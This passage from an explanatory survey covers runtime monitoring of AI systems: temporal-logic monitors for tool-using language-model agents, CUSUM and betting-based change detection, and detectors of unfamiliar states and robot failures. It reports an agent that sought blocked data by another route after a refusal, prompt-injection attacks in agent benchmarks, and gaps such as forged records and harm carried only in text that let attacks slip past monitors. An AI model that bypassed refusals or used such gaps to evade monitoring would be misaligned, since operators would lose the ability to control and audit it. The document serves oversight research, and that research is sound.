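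The problem grows when the sensor is a learned system, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a runtime monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical states into the symbols the monitor reads. If the network misses a pedestrian and reports an empty road, even a flawless monitor will allow the car to accelerate. The paper adds that engineers can't directly monitor every property they have proved.

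Even accurate monitors can make a machine worse at its job. A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory used safety proofs to build fallback controllers for avoiding aircraft collisions. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team recognised situations in which the main controller and the fallback could interfere with each other and prevent progress towards the goal. The main controller might turn an aircraft towards its destination, the fallback might turn it away, and the two could repeat this indefinitely. Operators who checked only for collisions would not notice the lack of progress.

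The team therefore also tried to prove properties of the neural network itself, so that the network would need no fallback. They found this too difficult in general because the relation between a network's inputs and outputs is so complex, but they made progress with small networks and by reducing the range of inputs they had to check. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) instead describes letting a reinforcement-learning system learn inside verified limits, which avoids analysing the network. Engineers who can't write the safety condition can learn one from data, but they then need statistical checks because they have no proof.

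Platzer's examples of successful applications are ground robots, railways and a collision avoidance system for aircraft. In all three, a few quantities such as position and speed describe the danger well, and well-known equations describe how those quantities change. No such equations exist for a coding agent. Nobody can calculate what a website will return or how a colleague will answer an email, so a model monitor has little to compare with the result. The controller monitor is better suited to language-model agents, because engineers can still write formal rules about which commands an agent may issue.

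### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to much more capable AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

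Supporters of proofs point partly to the limits of testing. As Mitsch and colleagues also note, tests can reveal faults but can't show that none remain, while a proof covers every case the model allows, including those nobody thought to test. This matters more if a single failure could be catastrophic or if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Supporters also point out that checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so developers could let a powerful AI system they don't trust search for the proof and then check it with a small, simple program.

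Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the model matches the world closely enough. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof is about symbols, not the world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex for anyone to model in enough detail. To prove that an AI system's advice will never harm anyone, a developer would need a model of how people respond to advice. Specifying what counts as safe is just as hard. Mitsch and colleagues needed four definitions of safety for a robot in a corridor, and each left out some collisions.

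Supporters can answer that AI may also help to write the mathematical models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes, as a research agenda, using large general-purpose AI models to turn written requirements into candidate monitoring rules. It stresses that producing a monitor is not enough to assure safety during operation. Even when a prover confirms that a rule follows from a mathematical model, someone still has to establish that the model fits the world.

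ModelPlex answers part of the critics' objection because it continuously checks whether the machine's behaviour fits the model. But the braking example shows how much this answer depends on a working fallback and enough room to use it. Engineers can provide both for a robot that can stop, but an AI system that has already sent an email or published code may have no equivalent of brakes. Present evidence supports formal guarantees well for machines with simple, well-understood physics, but the critics have the stronger argument about AI systems that act among people.

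## Checking the actions of software agents against formal rules

A software agent built on a language model acts mainly through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to read a file, send an email or run a command. The software that carries out these calls can record each one with its arguments and result, even though no equation predicts which call will come next. Engineers can then check this record, or trace, against a specification, either while the agent works or afterwards. Computer scientists call this runtime verification and used it on ordinary software long before language models could call tools.

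The simplest rules check one call at a time. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment above a set amount, the software asks the user to confirm it. Some *AgentSpec* rules take earlier events into account, but the system isn't designed mainly for them. Many limits on agents depend on the order of events, as in the case of the agent that tried another route after the Medicare website refused it access.

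### From a sentence to a monitor

Suppose the operators adopt this rule: after a system refuses access to a resource, the agent may not seek that resource by another route without approval. An engineer starts by naming the events that matter. Here attempt(r, q) means that the agent tries to reach resource r by route q, refused(r, p) means that a system refuses access to r by route p, and approved(r) means that an authorised person approves access to r. Temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "since" to ordinary logic, can then express the rule:

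□ ∀r, p, q: (attempt(r, q) ∧ p ≠ q) → ¬(¬approved(r) S refused(r, p))

The box means "at every step" and ∀ means "for all". The symbols ∧, → and ¬ mean "and", "implies" and "not". "A S B" means that B happened at some point and A has been true ever since. The whole formula means that once a system has refused one route, the agent may not try a different route until someone approves access.

Whoever writes the formula has to decide details that the English sentence left open. This version lets the agent retry the same route, for example after a network fault. An approval given before the refusal doesn't count, and one given afterwards never expires.

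The monitor for this formula is a small program. For each resource, it stores the routes refused since the last approval. A refusal adds a route to the list, an approval clears the list, and an attempt by any route other than a listed one raises the alarm. Here it checks an invented trace of five events:

| Step | Event | Stored afterwards | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests payroll data from the file server | Nothing | No |
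| 2 | The file server refuses | Payroll: file server | No |
| 3 | The agent looks up a colleague in the staff directory | Payroll: file server | No |
| 4 | The agent requests payroll data from the database | Payroll: file server | Yes |
| 5 | The payroll manager approves access | Nothing | No |

The monitor raises an alert at step 4, and the approval at step 5 comes too late to prevent it. If the manager had approved access before the database request, the monitor would not have raised an alert, even though the request would have been identical. A rule based only on the current call would give the same result in both cases.

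Engineers can generate each monitor from a formula instead of programming it by hand. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns each formula into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for every event. In one of the paper's tests, the checks added 0.16 milliseconds per call, a short enough delay for a monitor to run between the agent and its tools and block step 4 before it happens.

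In a standard automaton for a "never" rule, the violated state is permanent. If the agent repeated its blocked database request after the manager's approval, the monitor would block it again, even though the request is now legitimate. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) therefore separates attempts from completed effects. The gate checks only whether the current request is allowed, while an audit record keeps the blocked attempt. Operators looking for loss of control need that record, because an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions is worth investigating even if every attempt fails.

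### "Never" and "eventually"

A breach of a "never" rule, such as the payroll rule, always shows in a finite trace, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. But no unfinished trace can prove a breach of the rule "After every refund, the agent eventually sends a confirmation", because an agent that has made 500 calls since the refund without confirming it could still do so on the 501st.

Xiao and colleagues' monitor keeps such a rule pending. When the session ends, it reminds the agent of anything outstanding and records a failure if the agent still does nothing. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores these rules only after the run ends. Neither approach helps with an agent that runs for months without a natural end, because detection could be delayed indefinitely.

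Operators can avoid this by setting a deadline. "Send a confirmation within ten calls" means the same as "never let ten calls pass after a refund without a confirmation", so a monitor can report a breach at the tenth call. Deadlines in hours also work if the log has reliable timestamps. A deadline that is too short will produce false alarms when the agent is merely slow.

A monitor can verify during the run that the agent has sent a required confirmation, but for a "never" rule it can report only that the agent has not broken the rule so far.

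### What monitors caught in recorded traces

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested formal monitoring in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using traces published by other researchers in AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo contains runs of office, banking and travel tasks, some of which include planted text meant to divert the agent. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless but the chain ends in harm. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules that require approval before an agent deletes something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device or setting. They then checked the traces with MonPoly, an existing monitoring program.

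The monitor flagged the harmful final step in 71.8% of the STAC chains. On AgentDojo runs by the model GPT-4o, it flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks but also 29.3% of the 123 ordinary runs. In just over half of the successful attacks, it raised the alarm before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. At these rates, if one run in 100 were an attack, only about 2% of alarms would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking.

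They also acknowledge that a list of risky words in tool names would have produced the same verdicts. Users in AgentDojo send a single message at the start, so they cannot approve anything later, and none of the traces contains an approval. The condition "without approval" was therefore always true, and the formal rule's verdicts depended only on the type of action. The STAC traces have almost the same problem, since only 3 of 483 chains contain approval language before the harmful step.

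The results therefore provide little evidence of how well formal monitors work when approvals are recorded. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, would be better for testing this because its agents must ask for approval before changing anything, and 52.5% of its 1,980 traces contain an approval before the change. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use it to measure how well the monitors detect them.

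Some AgentDojo traces do contain useful history, such as earlier payments. For these, Kekatos and colleagues replaced two general rules with more specific ones.

| Rule raises an alarm when the agent | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers money without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfers money to a payee absent from earlier account records | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Sends data out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
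| Emails someone absent from earlier directory records | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The specific rules reduced recall, but they reduced false alarms by a larger proportion. The false alarm rates come from only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs, but false alarms also fell when the team pooled ordinary runs from all the models in AgentDojo.

These rules depend on the records being genuine. In tests with forged entries, the simple versions missed at least 94% of the runs they had flagged before. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rules to accept a name only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. The forgeries they had tested no longer worked, and neither recall nor false alarms changed.

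Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs by 22 models. Their rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%, stopping about 71% of those that would otherwise have succeeded, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. Much of the improvement probably comes from giving the monitor a list of legitimate targets for each task, taken from the benchmark's reference solutions. In real use, the operators would have to write that list themselves as part of the agent's authorised scope.

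A third collection, R-Judge, shows a similar gap. It contains 571 agent records that its creators labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues then wrote rules from R-Judge's own list of risk types. These flagged 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct. How well the rules fit the task seems to matter more than the logic used to check them, but rules fitted this closely to one benchmark may do worse on others.

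### Full conformance is not safety

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, claim that their system AGENT-C makes agents follow their written rules in 100% of cases. When the model proposes a tool call, AGENT-C adds it to the trace of the run. It then checks whether the run could still end within the rules, using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If the run couldn't, AGENT-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After too many failures, AGENT-C records an error instead of acting.

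The team compared AGENT-C with *AgentSpec* and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent's output follows a written policy. With the open model Qwen3-32B on ordinary retail tasks from τ-bench, they obtained these results:

| Safeguard | Runs that kept to the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| *AgentSpec* | 84.1% | 37.4% |
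| AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into *AgentSpec*'s language themselves, so *AgentSpec*'s score also depends on how well they translated them. AGENT-C's rules can also query the shop's database, for instance to check who placed an order, but Kamath and colleagues say *AgentSpec*'s rules cannot.

More capable models needed the check too. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks, but in only 24% of tasks where the user pursued something the policy forbids. Putting the rules in the prompt is simpler, but it was less dependable in Xiao and colleagues' customer-service tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the rules in its prompt blocked 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. With their monitor, it blocked 98% and completed 90%. On a smaller model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden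 tasks, while the monitor still blocked 98%.

AGENT-C's perfect score follows from its design, because calls that break the rules never run and the evaluation measures conformance to the same policies that AGENT-C enforces. The score is good evidence that the software works as intended, but it can't show that the policies cover everything that could go wrong. Kamath and colleagues also report 0% harm, but that follows from full conformance, because they count harm only when the agent has also broken the policy.

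One of their own formulas is looser than the policy it represents. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the printed formula accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so an agent could satisfy the formula and still send a refund to the wrong card, unless the refund tool or another rule makes that check.

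### Estimating the risk of a later breach

A "never" rule may be triggered only when it is too late to do much. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead uses past traces to estimate how likely an agent is to reach a forbidden state later in the run. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

Experts first reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard then counts how often one combination of facts followed another in the past traces. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so ProbGuard estimates the probability of that step at 31/184, or about 17%. It also gives a small probability to steps that are possible but never occurred in the traces.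 The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the chain produces a warning. Suppose that with the stove on, the robot turns it off safely 70% of the time and leaves the kitchen 30% of the time. Once it has left, it returns in time in 80% of cases and breaks the rule in 20%. Let k be the chance of an eventual breach when the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, and a the chance when it is away:

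k = 0.3a

a = 0.8k + 0.2

Solving these gives k ≈ 0.08 and a ≈ 0.26. The robot therefore has a 92% chance of staying safe when it is in the kitchen and a 74% chance once it leaves. If the operators set the threshold at 80%, the monitor raises the alarm as soon as the robot leaves. But this small chain gives the same risk after one minute away as after nine, so a useful version would need to include the time away in its states.

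In tests on self-driving scenarios, ProbGuard's longest warning of a traffic violation or collision came 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. With stricter thresholds, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead. In household tasks, prompting the agent again after an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted again.

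Someone still has to define the forbidden states, so ProbGuard, like a fixed rule, can miss harms that nobody foresaw. It also estimates probabilities from the agent's past traces, so its estimates may be wrong after an update to the underlying model.

### Where the rules and the log fall short

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formal rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the AGENT-C rules from a policy document. An agent scored the same under these rules as under the handwritten ones, but they tested only one small model on one set of tasks. Xiao and colleagues also use a language model to draft formulas, then translate each formula back into English for a person to review. This helps the reviewer spot wrong conditions, though missing conditions are harder to notice.

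Errors can also enter when software matches tool names to the events in a formula. Kekatos and colleagues used a correct formula, but their software originally treated any tool name containing "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. Because "Slack" also contains those letters, their monitor counted 595 calls to tools for managing Slack users as approvals and raised no alarms afterwards. Fixing this raised recall on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

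A monitor also can't use information that the log leaves out. As Ferrando states it, two histories that require different verdicts must look different to the monitor. If the log in the payroll example recorded only that the agent had queried the database, and not which data it asked for, a forbidden payroll query would look exactly like a permitted stock query. The agent's own statement that someone approved an action also shouldn't count as evidence of approval in the log.

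Some actions never reach the log. Ferrando's guarantees apply only where engineers have installed a recording point, so they don't cover a program that contacts another service directly or the internal steps of an outside agent that has been delegated work. An agent can also cause harm through the text it writes. Of the AgentDojo attacks that Xiao and colleagues' rules missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of these had their effect entirely in the agent's written reply.

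In the remaining 18%, the agent used a permitted tool with legitimate values for the wrong purpose. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, describe an agent planning a medical evacuation flight. It requests protected medical status, plans a route, updates the cargo list and sends the aircraft across the front line. Each call is permissible alone, and the cargo field contains only the word "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition. Kekatos and colleagues combine separate checks on location, order and text. They report that in simulation the combination stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while any one or two of the checks let a substantial share through.

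That approach still works only if someone anticipated the misuse and wrote a rule for it. When the text and the calls both look ordinary, the tool log may contain no sign of the agent's purpose, and operators would have to look elsewhere, such as in the agent's written reasoning.

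## Watching for statistical change

Operators who have no rule or formal model for some part of a system's behaviour can still compare it with past behaviour. They record a baseline, a period in which the system worked acceptably, and raise an alarm when newer records differ from it by more than chance would explain. A change detected this way may not be an error, and the method can miss errors that involve no change. For example, the coin-collecting agent went to the same place before and after the researchers moved the coin, so a detector that compared only its movements with a baseline from training would have raised no alarm.

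### Inputs, outputs and errors

A distribution shift is a lasting difference between the data a system was built on and the data it now receives. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' records. The inputs shift if the hospital starts admitting older patients. The outputs shift if the software flags 9% of patients, up from 5% (invented figures). The error rate shifts if more of its predictions are wrong.

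Hospital staff can compare inputs and outputs immediately, without knowing which patients developed sepsis. To compare error rates, they need labelled outcomes, or records of the correct answers. These can arrive days later, and for a software agent, someone usually has to review the run to produce them.

Monitoring inputs and outputs can't replace monitoring outcomes, however. Suppose a new microbe makes sepsis especially severe in children. The children's records look the same as before, and unchanged software gives the same predictions for them, but more of those predictions are now wrong. Statisticians call this a concept shift, because the relation between the input and the right answer has changed. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change. If outputs change while inputs stay the same, the most likely explanation is that someone has altered the system, for instance with an update.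 Operators can run the same kind of comparison on other numbers, including attributions.

### The CUSUM test

Suppose reviewers mark each of an agent's decisions as a success or a failure, and 1% were failures during the baseline period. The operators want to know quickly if the rate rises to 3%. They could count failures in batches of 100, but even at the old rate about 8% of batches would contain three or more failures. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses the whole recent history instead. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes it in general form.

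The test gives each decision a number, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the new rate than at the old one:

- a failure scores ln(0.03/0.01) = +1.0986
- a success scores ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204

It then keeps a running score W, which starts at zero and can never fall below it:

W after this decision = max(0, W before + this decision's number)

The alarm sounds when the score W reaches a threshold b. A single failure raises the score from 0 to 1.10, and the next 54 successes bring it back to 0. If failures come faster than that, the score climbs. Eleven failures in a row raise it from 0 to 12.1.

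The reset at zero prevents a good record from hiding a new fault. At the old failure rate, the score falls by an average of 0.0092 per decision. Without the reset, 100,000 decisions at that rate would leave it at about −920. After the failure rate rose to 3%, the agent would have to make some 70,000 more decisions before the score even got back to zero.

The operators choose b according to how many false alarms they can accept. Setting it to ln(100,000) = 11.5 allows about one false alarm per 100,000 decisions. After the rise to 3%, each decision adds on average

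0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

so the score needs about 11.5/0.0132, or 875 decisions, to reach the threshold. By then the agent has failed about 26 times, compared with the 9 failures expected at the old rate. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would set off the alarm within a day of the change, and the operators would get a false alarm roughly every 100 days.

### What determines the delay

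The calculation above is an instance of a general law:

average delay ≈ threshold / information per decision

The information per decision is the average amount that one decision adds to the score after the change. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. Xie and colleagues report that when false alarms must be very rare, no test with the same false alarm rate can do much better than the one that uses this score.

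These delays, in decisions, follow from the law for a failure rate that starts at 1%:

| New failure rate | Information per decision | One false alarm per 10,000 | One per 100,000 | One per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.144 | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 700 | 875 | 1,050 |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 8,400 | 10,500 | 12,600 |

Tolerating ten times as many false alarms shortens the detection delay by only about a fifth, because the alarm threshold depends on the logarithm of the false alarm rate. The size of the change affects the delay far more. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% is a quarter as large as a rise from 1% to 3%, but takes twelve times as long to detect. At 1,000 decisions a day, detecting the smaller rise takes ten and a half days, during which the agent fails about 158 times instead of 105.

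Even that figure holds only if the operators built the test for a rise to 1.5%. If they built it for a rise to 3%, the score climbs on average only when the failure rate exceeds about 1.8%, so at a true rate of 1.5% it still falls, and any alarm is mostly due to chance. The version built for 1.5% does detect a rise to 3%, but it takes about 1,590 decisions instead of 875. Operators who don't know how bad a fault will be can run both versions, but they will get more false alarms.

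These delays are also measured only in labelled decisions. If reviewers check one decision in ten, a delay of 875 labelled decisions becomes 8,750 decisions, and any wait for the outcome adds to that.

A richer signal can greatly shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the law to the moment when a language model starts making things up. It measures 33 features at each token (a word or part of a word) and estimates the information at about 3.5 per token. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum average delay is 1.3 tokens. This figure comes from a simplified statistical model, and the allowance is generous, since a 500-token answer would produce about five false alarms.

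The basic test also assumes that results are independent, but an agent's failures often aren't. One broken website could cause eleven failed requests in a row and set off the alarm even though the agent has not changed.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average. Some operators want a stronger guarantee, such as a 95% chance of never having a false alarm. An ordinary significance test can't provide this if they repeat it every day and stop at the first significant result, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

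Statisticians have solved the problem with an argument about betting. In this argument, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the failure rate is still 1%. Her bet multiplies her money by 3 after a failure and by 0.9798 after a success. If the claim is true, the average factor is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.9798 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits the chance that her balance will *ever* reach 20 units to 1 in 20. Operators can therefore check her balance as often as they like, raise the alarm if it reaches 20, and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. Tests with this property are called "anytime-valid".

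The logarithm of her money is the CUSUM score without the reset, so the test has the weakness that the reset was meant to fix. After 1,000 normal decisions she would typically have about a ten-thousandth of a unit left and would need a long run of evidence to recover. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) describes a method that starts a new bet at every step and lets operators choose how to fund the bets. If the starting stakes add up to no more than one unit, the lifetime guarantee holds. If each bet starts with a whole unit, operators control only the average time to a false alarm, as with CUSUM, but the bets that must detect a late fault no longer start with ever smaller stakes.

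Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a bet of this kind to check a safety argument while a machine is running. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state of the machine. The number is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If it starts at 0.05, the chance that the machine ever becomes unsafe is at most 5%, by the same inequality. Engineers often train a neural network to supply this function, and then nobody can be sure that the number doesn't rise on average, particularly if conditions change after training.

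The monitor bets that it does rise. Its evidence starts at 1, and after each step the monitor multiplies it by

1 + stake × change in the barrier value

If the value goes from 0.10 to 0.12 and the stake is 5, the evidence is multiplied by 1.1. The monitor sets each stake before it sees the next step. It raises the stake after a sustained increase in the value and drops it to zero after a decline. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor sounds the alarm when the evidence reaches 20.

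The limit applies to one episode, a single run of the machine, so 1,000 episodes could still produce up to 50 false alarms on average. Cao and colleagues also hold the policy and the barrier fixed within each episode and allow retraining only between episodes, so their procedure does not cover a policy that learns as it acts.

In simulations with valid barriers, the highest false alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. In two systems with invalid barriers, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about four in five starting states. The team then tested a robot arm with a learned policy and injected faults, such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When the alarm triggered a protective stop, the arm left the workspace in 19 runs.

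The team cut the number of runs that left the workspace from 83 to 19 by lowering the threshold early in each run. With the standard threshold, 40 would have left. The change raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, although no fault-free run actually raised one. Even with the lower threshold, some faults took the arm outside within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping the arm also didn't help it complete its task, which it did in only 5.6% of the faulty runs with the stop and 6.7% without it.

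### Separating harmless from harmful shifts

If a hospital begins to see mostly young adults, the inputs to its sepsis software change, which is called a covariate shift, but the software may predict as well as before. A test that flags any change would raise an alarm and trigger retraining even then. WATCH is designed to avoid such alarms. It runs two betting tests side by side, one on the inputs alone and one on the software's errors.

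The main test ranks each new error among the errors on earlier, labelled cases. If two of 99 earlier errors were larger, the new case gets a value between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as nothing has changed, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, whatever the distribution of errors. The test is a series of bets that they are not equally likely. Operators therefore don't need to know the distribution of errors before or after the change, which basic CUSUM requires.

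The second test needs no labels and measures how far new inputs lie from earlier ones. When it finds a shift, WATCH starts to reweight the earlier cases so that they resemble the new inputs. In the hospital example, earlier young patients would count for more. The main test then asks whether the errors are larger than they should be for patients of this kind. Together the two tests suggest a cause:

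| Inputs | Errors, after reweighting | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | As expected | Mild covariate shift, no alarm |
| Changed | Unexpected | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| Unchanged | Unexpected | Concept shift |

The standard test raised unnecessary alarms on medical spending data that shifted harmlessly after the 500th case, while WATCH did not. A slight brightening of photographs also set off the standard test but not WATCH, which raised an alarm when the brightening became severe.

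Prinster and colleagues also measured how many cases passed between a harmful concept shift and the alarm. They compared WATCH with an older method that tracks the error rate directly, first with a 1% lifetime limit on false alarms, then with one false alarm allowed per 20,000 cases on average.

| Data set | WATCH, lifetime limit | Older method, lifetime limit | WATCH, average limit | Older method, average limit |
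|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH's large lead under the lifetime limit mostly disappears under the average limit, so that lead matters most to operators who need the stricter lifetime limit. The standard betting test, which does not reweight, was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer needless alarms.

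Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theorem behind the guarantee needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and say the experiments are unaffected. All the experiments used fairly small neural networks that make one prediction at a time, and the team leaves AI agents to future work.

### Unfamiliar states in reinforcement learning

An agent trained by reinforcement learning partly creates its own inputs, since each action affects what it observes next. A small fault in a motor can therefore lead a robot, step by step, into states that it never met in training. Researchers have built out-of-distribution detectors, which score how unfamiliar the current situation is, for this purpose. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight of them, including these five:

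| Detector | The score is high when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The state is far from the average training state, relative to the normal spread | Assumes that normal states form a roughly elliptical cloud |
| Dynamics model | The next state differs from the one predicted from the current state and action | Needs a reliable model of the surroundings |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several models trained on resampled data disagree | Disagreement is not a probability of error |
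| Autoencoder | A network trained to compress and rebuild normal data rebuilds the new data badly | Sometimes rebuilds abnormal data well |
| CUSUM | Small deviations accumulate | Can miss brief anomalies |

In one study, researchers trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and introduced nine kinds of anomaly. Several detectors were accurate when the observations were corrupted or conditions switched abruptly. Delayed observations and faults that depend on the agent's own actions remained hard to detect. A delayed reading is a real reading from a moment earlier, so it may look normal. These results come from one agent in one simulated environment, and the detectors may rank differently elsewhere.

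Earlier research also showed that detectors have difficulty with patterns over time. In 2021, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro compared three detection methods in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that ensembles worked best. But *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced disturbances that are correlated over time, and the leading detectors failed on them. A sensor error that always points the same way can do more harm than a random one of the same size, even though each reading may look just as normal.

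### Why unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

A detector can identify unfamiliar states perfectly and still be a poor guide to failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford thesis, describes a simulated task in which two robots had to close a box. When Agia changed the box's size and shape beyond anything in the training data, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared what the robots saw with recordings of successful runs flagged every run with these unfamiliar boxes, so their alarms did not help predict which runs would fail. With familiar boxes, the policy failed in 9% of runs.

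One of Cao and colleagues' simulations had a similar result. They added a disturbance that made the barrier certificate invalid, so it no longer guaranteed that the system would stay in its safe set. The monitor raised the alarm in 47% of runs. These alarms were correct about the certificate, but the system never left its safe set.

Whether such an alarm is false depends on how the operators defined the intended envelope. If they allow the system to work only in conditions they have tested, an unfamiliar state is outside the envelope even if no harm follows, and stopping the system may be right. If they defined the envelope by results, they need a detector that responds to signs of failure.

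### Watching a robot fail

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, looks for two such signs, one of which is erratic switching between plans. It watches policies that plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. A robot in control of its task mostly keeps to its plan, but one that is about to fail may switch, for example, between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

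A policy may choose partly at random between two sensible routes, so a difference between two single plans is weak evidence of failure. Sentinel draws many plans at each step and measures how far their distribution has moved since the previous step. It adds up these distances during the run, much like CUSUM without the reset, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that 95% of successful runs stayed below. To set that level, Agia needed 50 successful runs in simulation, or 10 on a real robot, and no examples of failure.

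This fast check misses a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. A second, slower monitor checks whether the robot is making progress by sending video of the run to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text. Agia used GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds on average to answer. In the box-closing task, GPT-4o classified 9% of successful runs as failures when given video, but all of them when given only a single image.

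In simulated tasks where most failures were of the calm kind, the fast check alone caught 44% of them. The two monitors together caught 93%, and the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. Agia also tested them on a real robot that had to push a chair under a table:

| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of plans | 80% | 10% | 9.8 seconds |
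| Progress on video | 90% | 0% | 12.9 seconds |
| Both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 seconds |

The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so a single run shifts the detection rate or the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points. The fast check's 5% limit on false alarms holds only for runs that resemble the successful ones used to set its threshold, and retraining the policy could change what a normal run looks like. Agia designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them, which may be soon enough for a robot pushing a chair but too late for one carrying something fragile.

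## Using explanations of individual decisions to find faults

Statistical monitors compare a system's inputs, outputs and errors with a baseline, but they don't show why the system made a particular decision. Kieseberg and colleagues expected that operators with explanations of individual decisions would often find it straightforward to identify loss of control. Researchers have tested this idea mainly with attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a decision. In these tests, attributions were much better for checking a suspected fault than for revealing an unsuspected one.

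### How attribution methods work

A model small enough to check by hand shows what the scores mean:

f = x₁ + x₂

In the training data, x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2. Their averages are 0.5 and 1.5, and the average output is 2. When x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1.2, the output is 2.1.

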